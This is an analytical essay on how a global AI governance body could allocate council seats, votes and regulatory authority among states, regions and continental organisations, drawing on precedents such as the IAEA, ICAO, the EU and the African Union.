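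Designated members can return every year, and most do. As early as 1969, the United States described them as "11 de facto permanent members". The most advanced state in a region also may not represent the other states there. South Africa held a designated seat for its area in 1957, 1963 and 1973, although other African states kept it out of their group throughout apartheid.

Under this rule, an AI body's outgoing council might pick the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Canada, Israel, China, Japan, South Korea and India as the ten states most advanced in AI. It would then add one state from each of the three regional groups not yet represented, perhaps South Africa, Brazil and Poland. The plenary would elect the other 22 members, with seats divided in this example in proportion to the number of states in each group.

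| Regional group | Ten most advanced | Most advanced in its group | Elected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 0 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Asia-Pacific | 4 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Eastern Europe | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Western Europe and others | 6 | 0 | 3 | 9 |

Compared with a simple split by states, the Western group would gain four seats and Africa would lose three. The 13 designated states could together block any decision that needed two-thirds. Belgium argued in 1985 that no reform of the IAEA Board could succeed unless it kept this "blocking third". As frontier states, the United States and China would have permanent seats, but only two of the 35 votes. If the council decided by simple majority, as the IAEA Board usually does, it could limit training runs even if both objected.

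The ranking would also create a conflict of interest, because a state in tenth place would sit on the council that decided whether it was still in the top ten. Governments have also never agreed on how to measure nuclear advancement. In 1988 a working group tried six ways of allocating Board seats: by the number of states in each area, population, nuclear power, research capability, production of raw materials and financial contribution. It concluded that relying on any one of them was futile. In the 1990s a group of experts found fair support for a list of criteria but couldn't agree on how to weight them. Ranking countries on AI would be harder still, because the order of the leading countries can change in a year.

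Powerful states that join late get seats more easily than existing members that have too few. When China joined the IAEA in 1984, Mayhew reports, the Board agreed to create a designated seat for it "unanimously and even without any discussion". By then African and Asian states had spent seven years asking for more elected seats without success. An AI body could probably add a seat for a frontier state that joined later, but states that started with too few seats might wait decades for more.

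### The ICAO Council: importance, facilities and geography

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) also rewards capability, but leaves the choice to the whole membership. Its rule goes back to 1944, when the *Interim Agreement on International Civil Aviation* (on Lawphil) created a temporary council of at most 21 states. The council now has 36. Every three years the plenary, called the Assembly, elects it in three parts, which Uniting Aviation's *The ICAO Assembly has elected this new Council for a three-year term* (2025) sets out:

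- Part I is for states of "chief importance in air transport".
- Part II is for other states that contribute most to facilities for international air navigation.
- Part III is for states not already on the council whose election ensures that all major geographic areas have a member there.

Turnover differs greatly among the three parts of the ICAO council. ICAO's list for 2025–2028 has the same ten states in Part I as the 2022 list in Xinhua's *41st ICAO elects 36 members to new council* (2022). Nine of the twelve Part II states returned, but only five of the fourteen Part III states did.

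Part III has no fixed quota for each region, so seats are spread unevenly. The present council has ten members from the UN's Western group, nine from Asia-Pacific, eight from Africa, eight from Latin America and the Caribbean, and one, Poland, from Eastern Europe. No African state is in Part I, so Africa relies on the other two parts for all its seats.

An AI council on this model could have ten seats for the states most important in AI, twelve for those that contribute most to shared safety work, and fourteen to spread the membership geographically. The seats for shared work are the best idea in the model because they would reward states for making AI safer rather than for building more of it. A country with no frontier developer, such as Norway or Kenya, could earn one of these seats by running a testing laboratory or providing computing power for other countries to use.

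The drawback is that a capable state can lose an election. Russia lost its Part I seat in 2022, the year it invaded Ukraine, and it isn't on the 2025 list. International aviation can carry on without Russia on the council, but a limit on training runs would be much more at risk if the plenary voted the United States or China off the council that enforced it. Founders using this model would probably have to guarantee those two seats, which would bring back the permanent membership that many developing countries dislike at the IAEA.

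### The UN's scientific panel on AI

The UN has already tried to balance regions in one AI body, its 40-member scientific panel. In resolution 79/325, the General Assembly asked for "balanced geographic representation" and allowed no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one, and up to three vice-chairs must be chosen with geography and gender in mind.

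Negotiators added some of these rules late. A June 2025 draft from the UN General Assembly had the rule on co-chairs and listed geographic balance among the selection criteria, but it did not limit how many members could share a nationality. It also only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, whereas the final text requires them to.

The open call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025. It covered core AI research, applications in fields such as health and climate, and related work on ethics and governance, according to CADE's *Launch of open call for Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*. The United Nations' *FAQ* gives a total of more than 2,600 applicants from over 140 countries. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office reviewed the candidates, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon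 the appointment of the members*. Guterres then proposed 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them all on 12 February 2026, in a recorded vote that the United States had requested. The 19 women and 21 men will serve until February 2029. They elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, as co-chairs.

The 40 members come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. The second column of this table shows how many members come from each UN group, based on the list that IISD published. The other two columns show how many each group would have under exact proportionality.

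| Regional group | Panel members | In proportion to states | In proportion to population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 8 | 11.2 | 7.6 |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 | 11.2 | 22.9 |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 6.8 | 3.2 |
| Western Europe and others | 15 | 6.0 | 4.6 |

The Western group's share of members is two and a half times its share of states. Every other group has a smaller share of members than of states, but only Asia-Pacific has a smaller share of members than of population. Some imbalance was likely because outstanding expertise is also a criterion in the resolution, and Western countries have a large share of the world's AI researchers.

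The split between developed and developing countries is closer, but it depends on how those terms are defined, and the resolution doesn't define them. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, classes Europe, North America, Australia, New Zealand, Israel, Japan and South Korea as developed. By that definition, 21 members come from developing countries and 19 from developed ones. Four of the 21 come from high-income countries: Singapore, the United Arab Emirates, Chile, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. If high-income countries count as developed, developing countries have 17 members, a minority.

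The experts serve in a personal capacity, so these numbers aren't equivalent to shares of votes on a council of governments. Latvia's panel member takes no instructions from the Latvian government and can't commit it to anything. The 156 UN members without a national on the panel haven't lost any authority either, because the panel only assesses evidence. Regional balance can bring in people who know how AI systems perform in languages and conditions that researchers elsewhere overlook. It may also make governments more willing to believe the panel's reports, but it can't show that a region agrees with them.

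Nationality is only a rough guide to what an expert knows or whose interests they share. CTV News reported that the French member is a senior director at Google DeepMind and the Ethiopian member a principal research scientist at Microsoft. The resolution limits each employer to two members, but several American companies could still have two each.

Governments still care a good deal about where the experts come from. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that Iran wanted the panel to hear "the voice of developing countries", while Ukraine objected to the Russian expert because of links with Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. Ukraine argued that a formally independent person can still depend on a government, which is a reasonable worry about members from many countries. The disclosure rules help with this far more than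 regional balance does.

### Who speaks for a region?

A regional seat on a council of governments is supposed to represent the region's other states as well as the one that holds it. This is doubtful in Asia-Pacific, a group that includes China, Japan, Iran, India and Tuvalu, as well as 44 of the 118 states absent from the main AI initiatives. If South Korea held a seat, it would have little reason to argue for Nepal's interests over those of its own chip industry.

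Founders could draw smaller regions, as the IAEA does by dividing Asia and the Pacific into three areas. African states already divide the seats that UN bodies reserve for them among five sub-regions. If Africa had ten seats on an AI council, each sub-region could have two. States in a smaller region are more likely to share some problems, such as unreliable electricity or a common language that AI models handle badly, but drawing more regions also creates more borders to dispute.

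Large states also tend to win a region's seats repeatedly, and rotation is the obvious remedy. If Africa had ten seats with two-year terms and every state took its turn, each would serve two years out of about every eleven. If five large states always held half of Asia-Pacific's ten seats, the other 49 would share the remaining five, and each would serve two years out of about every twenty. A ban on immediate re-election, like the IAEA's, forces some rotation, but the Group of 77 opposed the IAEA's ban because the most advanced states face no such limit. Such a ban also doesn't guarantee equal turns. In 1977 Pakistan calculated that states in Africa, the Middle East and South Asia waited over nine years on average for a turn on the IAEA's Board, while those elsewhere waited less than six.

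Applying strict rotation to the frontier states would be a mistake, because the United States would be absent from the council for most of every decade, including during decisions about American training runs. Rotation therefore works best for the elected seats on a council that, like the IAEA Board, has separate seats for the most capable members.

Seats reserved for small states would protect them from larger neighbours. Nearly forty UN members have fewer than a million people. With two reserved seats and two-year terms, the council would always include small states, but each one would serve only about once in 37 years. Those holding the seats would need to consult the others, and a government with few diplomats would need money and staff to do that.

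The UN groups also still follow Cold War divisions. Eastern Europe remains a separate group, although eleven of its members have joined the EU. Fifteen other EU members are in the Western group, and Cyprus is in Asia-Pacific. The United States belongs to no group but counts as Western in elections. Australia and New Zealand also count as Western. UNODA's *Regional Groups* covers a disarmament forum in which the Western group includes Argentina and Japan, and China forms a "Group of One".

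Groups based on continents would look more natural than the UN groups. The groups in ILO (2024) put the United States with Latin America and the Caribbean, and Australia and New Zealand with Asia. But redrawing the groups would leave some states worse off. If founders adopted four continental groups and split 35 seats by the number of states in each, the Americas would get six. Latin America and the Caribbean would get six on their own under the UN groups, but here they would have to share them with the United States and Canada.

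Different bodies can also place the same state in different regions, or in none. Kazakhstan stands for election in the UN's Asia-Pacific group but belongs to the Eastern European group in the disarmament forum. At the IAEA, it tried for more than 30 years to join a group and got into the Far East group in late 2025, after threatening to run against the Philippines for a seat. Twelve IAEA members still belong to no area and can't stand for the elected seats, since no group has to admit them.

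The IAEA tried to fix this in 1999 with an amendment that would enlarge the Board to 43 seats. The amendment can take effect only after 120 members accept it and 90% of members voting approve a list assigning every state to an area. The voting threshold is that high partly because Arab states objected to having Israel in the Middle East group. No list has passed, and only 68 members had accepted the amendment by 2025. An AI treaty should assign every member to a region from the start. It should probably use the UN groups despite their faults, because negotiating new regions could delay work on AI by years.

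Shared constituencies would give every state some representation at all times. Each seat would belong to a few countries, which would choose one person to speak and vote for them. The IMF's executive board works this way. Its 25 directors represent about 190 member countries, and most directors represent several. An AI council with 35 seats for 193 states would average between five and six states per seat, and countries could group themselves by need instead of location. Small states could pool their technical staff, which might help them more than an occasional turn on the council.

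Countries that share a seat may disagree. An IMF director has to cast all of a constituency's votes together. Under the same rule on an AI council, a country's vote would count for a limit on training runs if its partners favoured one, even if it objected. The council could instead let each seat divide its vote, or it could record the objection. Otherwise the partners would need a way to settle disputes among themselves, and most constituencies have no common institutions that could do this.

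## Votes and regulatory authority for continental organisations

A continental organisation has common institutions, which most groups of states sharing a council seat lack. The African Union, for example, has an assembly of heads of state that can adopt a common position and a permanent staff that can argue for it. The Union can also sign treaties, pay contributions and take legal responsibility for breaking a rule. A regional group such as Asia-Pacific can do none of this, because it exists mainly to fill seats. Founders of an AI body could therefore let a continental organisation join as a member, with or without its member states.

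The African Union already has a seat of this kind in the G20, which admitted it as a permanent member in September 2023, and South Africa kept its own seat. The G20 takes no votes, so nobody had to decide how many votes the African Union should have, or what would happen if it disagreed with South Africa. An AI body that votes would have to settle both questions.

In a 2005 position called the Ezulwini Consensus, the African Union's members asked for at least two permanent seats with a veto and five elected seats on the UN Security Council. States would hold the seats, and the African Union would choose which states. On an AI council, this method would let African governments pick members with relevant expertise without needing votes from other continents. But a state chosen this way could still vote as it liked, and the African Union has so far avoided naming the states that would hold the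 permanent seats.

### How the EU casts its members' votes

Most treaties that admit a continental organisation use much the same clause, which refers to "regional economic integration organisations", though the EU is its main user. *Voting rights in treaties* (Schouten, Balasubramaniam and Love, 2024), a briefing from the advocacy group Knowledge Ecology International, collects the wording from dozens of treaties. In the Paris Agreement on climate change, an organisation has as many votes on matters within its competence as it has member states that are parties to the treaty. It can't vote if any of those states votes for itself, and vice versa.

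Competence here means legal authority that the member states have transferred to the organisation. In an AI body with this clause, the EU might cast 27 votes on a testing standard for medical software, which EU law covers. The 27 governments would cast their own votes on an exemption for intelligence agencies, because national security remains their responsibility.

The clause therefore doesn't give Europe double representation, at least in vote weight. In a body with 193 member states, EU countries would have 27 votes, or 14%, whether they cast them separately or together. The World Trade Organization's founding agreement explicitly caps the combined votes of the EU and its members at the number of EU members.

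If a proposal needed a simple majority and all other states voted by coin toss, a single state's vote would decide the outcome about 6% of the time, and a block of 27 votes would decide it about 96% of the time. Real votes are rarely so close, so both figures are too high, but they show why other governments care about the clause. Any 27 states could agree to vote together, but they would have to renew the agreement for every vote, whereas EU members have a legal duty to stick to the common position.

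The EU may also have an advantage when states miss meetings. Suppose 100 of the other 166 states send delegates to a meeting, along with 15 of the EU's 27. The EU has 27 of 127 votes, or 21%, if it can vote for its absent members, but 15 of 115, or 13%, if only members in the room count.

Whether the EU could vote for absent member states caused a dispute during the World Health Organization (WHO) talks on a pandemic agreement. A draft from November 2024 would have restricted voting to parties "duly accredited and present during the voting". According to Schouten and colleagues, EU negotiators threatened to walk out if this restriction was adopted. At a conference on industrial design law the same month, the EU went further and asked for a vote for every EU country, including those that hadn't joined the treaty. Other governments refused, but agreed that the EU could vote for members that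 had joined the treaty but were absent.

Treaties have settled the number of votes in several ways:

| Treaty | Votes for the organisation |
|---|---|
| Paris Agreement (2015) | One for each member state that is a party |
| Washington treaty on integrated circuits (1989) | One for each member state that is a party and is present |
| Hague Conference on Private International Law (2005 statute) | One for each member state that has transferred competence on the matter and registered for the meeting |
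| Convention on Antarctic marine life (1980) | One |
| Common Fund for Commodities (1980) | None, but no financial obligations either |

For an AI body, I would prefer to let every state appoint another to vote on its behalf, instead of making the EU bring 27 delegates. A small island state is much more likely than Belgium to miss a meeting, and it has no organisation to vote for it. At the UN's intellectual property agency, a delegate can normally vote for only one state, so the clause that lets the EU vote for its members gives it a convenience that poorer states lack.

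### The dispute over the AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has produced the first binding treaty on AI. The EU ratified it at a ministerial meeting in Moldova in May 2026, according to CADE's *European Union ratifies Council of Europe AI convention*. The treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) explicitly allows the EU to join but leaves its number of votes to rules of procedure. The parties must adopt these rules by consensus within a year of the treaty taking effect, so a single party could block a voting rule it disliked.

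The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) argues that the EU should join without its member states, because the AI Act already covers nearly all the same ground and gives the EU exclusive competence. The Commission also wants the EU to have 27 votes. The usual clause wouldn't provide them, because it counts only member states that are parties, and there would be none. The EU also joined the Marrakesh Treaty, which makes it easier to produce books for blind people, without its member states, and Schouten and colleagues note that it has a single vote there.

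If the other 19 members of the Council of Europe all joined the AI convention, 27 votes would give the EU 59% of the total, enough to win any simple-majority vote alone. One vote would give it 5%, the same share as San Marino. Parties from outside Europe would reduce the EU's share in either case.

If the Commission can't get 27 votes for the EU, it will propose that EU states join alongside it, which would give them 27 votes between them anyway. The argument is partly about whether 27 states should have to accept a treaty one by one to get 27 votes. The EU can fairly reply that a treaty it joins binds all its members. Other parties can answer that if the EU wants to vote as 27 states, it should count as 27 states in other ways too. Its ratification doesn't count as 27. The convention takes effect after five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members, and if only the EU joins,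 those three have to come from the 19 members outside the EU.

Casting votes together also hides disagreements. Schouten and colleagues recall that Britain, then an EU member, was an early supporter of the treaty on books for blind people, while EU countries with large publishing industries opposed it. In 2019 Italy introduced a resolution on medicine prices at the WHO, but Germany, Hungary and Britain refused to join the consensus. If the EU had cast all its members' votes together, the countries that lost the internal argument would have been counted as supporters of the winning side. A common position on limits to training runs could likewise hide that one EU country wanted stricter limits than its neighbours.

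### Could the African Union or ASEAN use the clause?

An organisation needs more than a common position to use the clause. The treaty on books for blind people, for example, admits an organisation only if it has "its own legislation binding on all its Member States" on the subject. The EU meets this condition for AI because of the AI Act. The African Union currently does not, since its 2024 AI strategy is, as Okolo and Raji describe it, non-binding guidance that could lead to a binding instrument. ASEAN, the association of eleven South-East Asian states, does not meet it either, because its guide to AI governance is voluntary and its members decide by consensus.

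If continental organisations cast their members' votes, the African Union could be the largest single voter in a world body. It would have 54 of 193 votes, or 28%, twice as many as the EU. With ASEAN's 11 votes, the African Union and ASEAN would together have 65, the minimum needed to block a two-thirds decision.

A continental organisation would have fewer votes in a body that few of its members had joined. If WAICO let continental organisations join and adopted the standard clause, the African Union could cast 13 votes and ASEAN seven, based on SESEC's list of 37 members. Thirteen votes would be just enough to block a decision at a full meeting.

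Transferring the necessary powers would take years. The African Union's convention on cyber security and data protection dates from 2014 and took effect only in 2023, after fifteen states had ratified it. A treaty between African states also does not by itself give the African Union authority to regulate or negotiate for them.

The Hague Conference's version of the clause could allow a gradual start. If fifteen African states transferred powers over AI testing to the African Union, it would cast fifteen votes on that subject. The Hague wording stops all of an organisation's members from voting whenever the organisation votes, so founders would have to change it to let the other 39 African states keep their own votes.

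A smaller African organisation might pass the test sooner. ECOWAS, the West African bloc, adopted a binding act on data protection in 2010. But its members also belong to the African Union, so founders would need a rule for overlapping organisations. Under the Patent Law Treaty (2000), an organisation can't vote if any of its members that has joined the treaty also belongs to another organisation that is voting. If ECOWAS voted on data, this rule would prevent the African Union from voting for any state, even those outside ECOWAS, such as Kenya. It would be fairer to exclude only the shared members from the larger organisation's count.

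Until then, the founders could admit the African Union without a vote, or with only one. One extra vote would barely matter in the plenary, raising Africa's share from 28.0% to 28.4%. A seat on a small council would matter more. Even without a vote, the African Union could speak there for states waiting for their turn, propose decisions and read the same documents as the other members.

No state has a majority of the population in Africa, the EU or ASEAN, which weakens the common objection that a region's largest state would control its organisation. Nigeria has about 15% of Africa's people, Germany 19% of the EU's and Indonesia 41% of ASEAN's. ASEAN also decides by consensus, so Laos has as much power to block a position as Indonesia. But influence over AI may depend more on money and technical staff than on population, so the few governments with their own experts might still dominate.

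The objection is much stronger when a continent includes a frontier state. The Organization of American States is based in Washington, and the United States has a third of the population of the Americas and nearly all of their AI industry. If that organisation cast 35 votes on training runs, Latin American governments might in effect be giving their votes to the state they most want to restrain. Asia has no continental organisation, so a body made up only of continental members would have no obvious place for China, India or Japan.

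The clause gives member states some protection, because a state that dislikes the common position can cast its own vote, which forces the other members to vote individually too. EU law takes away much of this freedom where the EU has exclusive competence. An African or Asian organisation with weaker institutions would probably want its members to keep this freedom, although any one government could then stop them from voting as a bloc.

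### Three ways to divide authority

A global AI body would have to allocate regulatory authority as well as votes. *How We Apply the Coding Scheme*, a 2017 book chapter on measuring the authority of international organisations, distinguishes between pooling authority, where states make decisions jointly, and delegating it to an independent body. The AI body's members could pool their authority by voting on a safety rule, then delegate enforcement to a world agency, a continental agency or national regulators.

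The EU has gone furthest in dividing this work for AI:

| Task | Who does it in the EU |
|---|---|
| Evaluate general-purpose AI models | The AI Office, part of the European Commission |
| Receive incident reports | The AI Office for the most capable models, national authorities for high-risk uses such as medical software |
| Write technical standards | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request |
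| Inspect companies | The AI Office for models, national authorities for most other AI products |
| Approve transfers of personal data abroad | The Commission assesses other countries' protections, while national authorities enforce the rules |
| Decide where to store sensitive data | Mostly national governments, within limits set by EU law |

The EU's AI Office has well over a hundred staff. General-purpose models come from a small number of companies and reach every EU country at once, so it makes sense for one office to deal with them. A national authority can more easily investigate a hospital that misuses a diagnostic tool. The AI Board, with one representative from each member state, advises the Commission and tries to keep national practice consistent, but it can't fine a company. Unequal capacity is a problem even in the EU, where many governments missed the August 2025 deadline for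 naming their national authorities.

The WHO is a global organisation divided into six regions. The governments in each region nominate its director, whom the WHO's Executive Board then appoints, and this gives the regions unusual independence. By contrast, the UN's food agency appoints its regional heads itself, according to *How We Apply the Coding Scheme*. The paper also finds that the regional branches of most global organisations have little influence on decisions about the whole organisation.

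The WHO had about 9,400 staff at the start of 2025, most of them outside its headquarters, and its main budget for 2026 and 2027 is $4.2 billion. Its regional offices can adapt global advice to local conditions and know the ministries they work with. But critics partly blamed the slow response to Ebola in West Africa in 2014 on unclear lines of authority between headquarters in Geneva and the African office. An AI body with regional offices would need to settle in advance whether headquarters or the regional office gives orders in an emergency.

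The African Union has the least authority of the three. In its AI strategy, it asks governments to build skills and infrastructure, manage risks and cooperate with one another. In its 2022 data policy framework, it encourages them to set up independent data regulators and agree on common rules for moving data across borders. Neither document gives the Union power to inspect a company or overrule a government. Its 2024 budget, including peace operations, was about $600 million, much of it from outside donors.

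The African Union has acted on health despite limited funding and legal authority. In August 2024 its disease control agency, Africa CDC, declared mpox a continental emergency a day before the WHO declared a global one. The declaration couldn't compel governments to act, but it drew attention and funding to the outbreak. An African AI agency could start similarly, by collecting incident reports and issuing warnings, before governments gave it any regulatory powers.

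### Which level should do each task?

Most model evaluation belongs at the world level, because the same model is available in many countries and it would be wasteful for 193 states each to test whether it can help to build a biological weapon. A world body could set the methods and let a few well-equipped laboratories do the tests. Tests that depend on language or local conditions are the exception. A model might refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in Hausa, and a laboratory in California may not check for this. Continental organisations could pay for these tests, which small states could rarely afford alone.

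Developers and their governments will resist giving outsiders full access to unreleased models, so tests that need such access will probably have to take place in the developer's home country, with a national regulator in charge and experts from other countries checking the methods.

Incident reports should start with national authorities, which can question a company or shut down a system quickly. But AI incidents can spread too fast for a report to wait for a ministerial meeting. Under the WHO's health regulations, each government has a contact point and must notify the WHO within 24 hours of concluding that an outbreak may be an international emergency. The notice goes to a contact point in the WHO's regional office, which passes it on.

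The same chain would work for AI, except that a report about a frontier model should go to the world body and the regional office at the same time, because the regional office might have nothing to add. The world body should also be able to receive warnings from employees and researchers, because a government might hide an incident at a valuable company. The WHO can already use unofficial reports and ask governments to verify them.

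Standards are harder to assign to one level. World standards spare companies the cost of meeting several sets of rules and stop them from moving to the country with the weakest rules. But they tend to reflect the priorities of the states with the most experts, which may not share the African Union's concern about electronic waste and water. A sensible compromise would be to set minimum world standards for severe risks, which continents and states could exceed, and let them set their own standards for less severe risks.

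Gaps between regional rules will remain even then. The Council of Europe's convention allows for them by letting EU countries apply EU rules among themselves, provided that they respect the convention's purpose and apply it fully to other parties. Regulators in large markets can impose their extra rules on foreign companies, but a company might leave a small market rather than comply. African states would therefore gain more from a shared continental standard than the United States would from an American one.

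Nuclear inspection offers a useful precedent. Euratom, the EU's nuclear organisation, inspects civilian nuclear material in EU countries. Under an agreement signed in 1973, the IAEA uses Euratom's findings but also takes its own measurements. A continental AI inspectorate could work with a world body in the same way. This would save money, and governments might accept continental inspectors more readily than inspectors from a rival power.

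But this precedent helps little with the AI systems that most need inspection. Neither the United States nor China belongs to a continental organisation that could inspect its laboratories, and each would suspect the other's regulator of protecting domestic companies. A limit on training runs therefore needs inspectors from a world body or from the two states themselves. Continental organisations are more useful for checking data centres elsewhere. The precedent is also weak because uranium is easier to measure than a training run, which developers could split between several sites.

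Continental organisations are well suited to regulating data transfers, because neighbours trade heavily with one another and can agree on a common level of protection. The EU lets personal data move freely between its members and decides as a bloc which other countries protect it well enough. An African equivalent would give states more bargaining power than 54 separate agreements with foreign technology companies. Africa's free-trade area has a protocol on digital trade, but each state has to ratify it.

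Governments usually want to keep sensitive data, such as police, health and military records, at home under their own courts, but a state with no secure data centre may be safer storing them elsewhere. Estonia keeps copies of important government records in Luxembourg, in a "data embassy" that remains under Estonian control. A continental organisation could offer a similar service, with each state holding its own encryption keys to reduce the risk that the country hosting the servers gains access to its neighbours' secrets.

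An AI body would also handle sensitive data, such as safety plans and details of weaknesses in models. It should leave most of this data with national regulators and let its inspectors read it on site. A global archive of unpatched weaknesses would be an obvious target for hackers, and sending copies to every continental office would increase the risk.

Unequal capacity affects all these tasks. Okolo and Raji report that 37% of people in Africa use the internet, compared with 67% worldwide, and that about 13 African countries had an AI strategy or draft policy by July 2025. Giving a continent authority without money would leave many of its people less protected than Europeans. A world fund could pay for continental laboratories according to need. The fund should also let a state buy help from another continent, since the state's neighbours may have no more experts than it does.

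### The World Data Organization

No world body controls data transfers today. The World Data Organization in Beijing is a non-governmental association registered in China, and Cheng (2026), in *China inaugurates World Data Organization in Beijing*, reports that it won't set binding rules. Its name suggests more authority, as does the nickname repeated in SESEC's *World Data Organization Launches in Beijing as “WTO for Data”*. Unlike the World Data Organization, the World Trade Organization has mostly states as members, and its rules bind them.

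The World Data Organization began work on 30 March 2026. Xinhua's *World Data Organization established in Beijing* (2026) describes the organisation's founders as "relevant entities and individuals in the global data sector". At the first meeting, members adopted a charter and elected a council and a board of supervisors. A Gambian diplomat who chairs a UN commission on technology told them that the organisation would let countries take part in decisions on data governance. However, countries aren't members, so they have no votes of their own.

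Members of the World Data Organization include companies, universities, think tanks, financial institutions and international organisations, according to CGTN (2026). The organisation told Cheng that its rules ensure equal participation and voting rights. If that means one member, one vote, the African Union could join and have the same vote as a software company. The blogger onibaba pointed out in *Behold! The World Data Organization* that the charter wasn't public at the launch. It is therefore hard to say whether every kind of member can vote on everything.

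Nearly 70% of the members at the launch were companies, according to SESEC. With equal votes, the companies could win a two-thirds decision if they all agreed. CGTN reported more than 200 members from over 40 countries in March, but in October Xinhua said only that there were more than a hundred.

The organisation could still influence data rules, because companies often adopt a common technical standard before governments make it compulsory. According to *世界数据组织与DONA基金会签署合作谅解备忘录* (高, 2026), it had five specialist branches by November, including one for data cooperation between China and ASEAN. It also held a forum with China's internet regulator and agreed to work on standards with the DONA Foundation, which coordinates a system of permanent identifiers for digital objects. Its recommendations may be useful, but they shouldn't count as decisions by governments. Members of an AI treaty would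 need to vote on any of its standards before the treaty adopted them.

### Certifying national regulators

Another way to divide authority is to have the world body check regulators instead of companies. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would work as follows:

1. The organisation sets minimum standards with the help of national regulators.
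2. Each state writes them into law and licenses frontier models, the companies that train them and large data centres.
3. The organisation assesses whether the laws and the regulator actually work, and certifies the state if they do.
4. Certified states refuse imports that rely on AI from uncertified ones, and may also stop exporting AI chips to them.

The import rule gives governments a reason to join. One proposal is to make the rule a condition of certification, so that a state would lose its certificate if it kept trading freely with uncertified countries. The trade restrictions would apply automatically unless governments agreed to remove them, whereas punishing a state that breaks an ordinary treaty takes a new political decision.

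The proposal would also help keep developers' secrets within their own countries, because national regulators would deal with the developers and the world body would examine the regulators. States without enough experts could ask the world body to monitor companies for them, but they would still have to impose any penalties themselves. A continental organisation could provide the same monitoring service.

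Some of the details are already out of date. Trager and colleagues, for example, would require a licence for models trained with more than 10^24 computing operations. The AI Act's threshold for the most capable models is ten times higher, and many models now exceed both. Trager and colleagues expected their number to change, but a world body would need a quick way to change it, because the threshold would often be wrong if two-thirds of 193 states had to approve every revision.

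The bigger problem is that the threat works best on states with little AI industry. Kenya could lose a great deal without a certificate, but countries that refused American AI products would also hurt themselves. Trager and colleagues admit that the whole arrangement could weaken if a few important markets left. Software is also harder to stop at a border than an aircraft or a ship, since people can use a model over the internet.

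Certification doesn't settle the argument about votes either. The proposed board would include frontier states, other states, technical experts and civil society, possibly with places reserved for the most advanced countries, as at the IAEA. The proposal doesn't include a decision rule. If a frontier state could veto the loss of its own certificate, its regulator would be under little pressure to comply, but if a simple majority could withdraw the certificate, the state might never join. At the least, a state should have no vote on its own certificate, and the assessors should publish their findings before the board decides.

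The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, is one of the models for the proposed AI organisation and shows how continental organisations could take part. It has about 40 members, including the European Commission and the Gulf Cooperation Council, but its standards apply to more than 200 jurisdictions. Nine regional bodies assess most of the others against the same standards. An AI organisation could certify the EU once for its supervision of general-purpose models, instead of certifying each of the 27 member states, because they all depend on the same AI Office for that supervision. It could also let an African body assess African regulators, but governments may be too lenient with their neighbours. The world organisation would therefore need the right to repeat an assessment, much as the IAEA makes its own measurements alongside Euratom's.

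## Rules that combine several principles

A board that certifies national regulators would still need a decision rule. Each way of sharing out votes lets some group of states exploit the others, but it also prevents an abuse that another allows, which is the case for combining them. Requiring a majority of states stops a few very large states from dictating to the rest. Requiring a majority of population stops many tiny states from doing the same. Requiring a majority of contributions stops members from spending money that others provided. A decision that meets more than one of these requirements is also harder to dismiss as the work of a faction.

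Founders can combine the principles by requiring separate majorities, or by averaging several measures into a single vote weight. Under separate majorities, a proposal that most states oppose fails even if its supporters have most of the world's people and money. Under an average, the same proposal can pass if its supporters' shares of people and money are large enough.

### States and population in the EU Council

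In the EU Council, ministers from the 27 governments adopt most laws by a double majority. According to the Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority*, at least 55% of the states (15 of 27) must vote in favour, and those states must have at least 65% of the EU's population.

Germany, France and Italy have about 47% of the EU's people, so under those two conditions alone they could stop any law. The rules therefore require a blocking minority to include at least four states. If only three vote against a law, it passes even when the 24 states supporting it have less than 65% of the population, and they could have as little as about 53%. Poptcheva and Devaney (2014) explain that this requirement makes it harder for large states to join forces against a proposal.

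The threshold for states rises to 72%, or 20 of the 27, when the proposal doesn't come from the European Commission. An AI body could copy this by setting a lower threshold for proposals from its technical staff than for those from a member government. The EU also gives some protection to a minority too small to block a law. According to EU Monitor's *Council decides by qualified majority vote*, opponents with at least 55% of what they need to block a law, or about 19% of the population, can ask for a postponement while the Council looks for a solution.

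In a world body of 193 states, the EU's rule would require 107 states with 65% of the world's people. India and China together have almost exactly the 35% needed to block, but they would need at least two allies because a blocking group must include four states. The United States would have very little weight under this rule, as one state in 193 with 4.2% of the population. The EU can leave money and technology out of its voting rule partly because its members differ much less in both than UN members do.

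### Why a tenth of the people can equal two-fifths

Double majorities can shift voting power in ways that are hard to see from the treaty. The five members in the earlier example have 40%, 40%, 10%, 7% and 3% of the population. Suppose a decision now needs the support of at least three members that together have at least 51% of the population. The table shows each member's number of swings, the cases in which its vote decides the outcome.

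| Population share | 51% of population only | Three members and 51% | Three members and 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| 40 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| 10 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| 7 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Winning combinations, out of 32 | 14 | 13 | 7 |

If a decision needs at least three members with at least 51% of the population, the member with 10% has as many swings as each of the two giants. The giants have 80% of the population between them but still need a third member. If they disagree, either giant can win with the 10% member and one of the smaller members, but not with only the 7% and 3% members, because those three have only 50%.

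A proposal therefore passes whenever at least three members support it, including at least two of the three most populous. It doesn't matter which two, so the three most populous members are interchangeable.

A small change in the population threshold can change this result. If the treaty required 50% instead of 51%, one giant and the two smallest members could form a majority, and the swings would be 7, 7, 5, 5 and 5. At 65%, each giant has a veto and the other three members can do little more than supply the third vote. Negotiators who had agreed on "a majority of states and of people" could still disagree about who should have power. They should count the swings for every draft before accepting a percentage.

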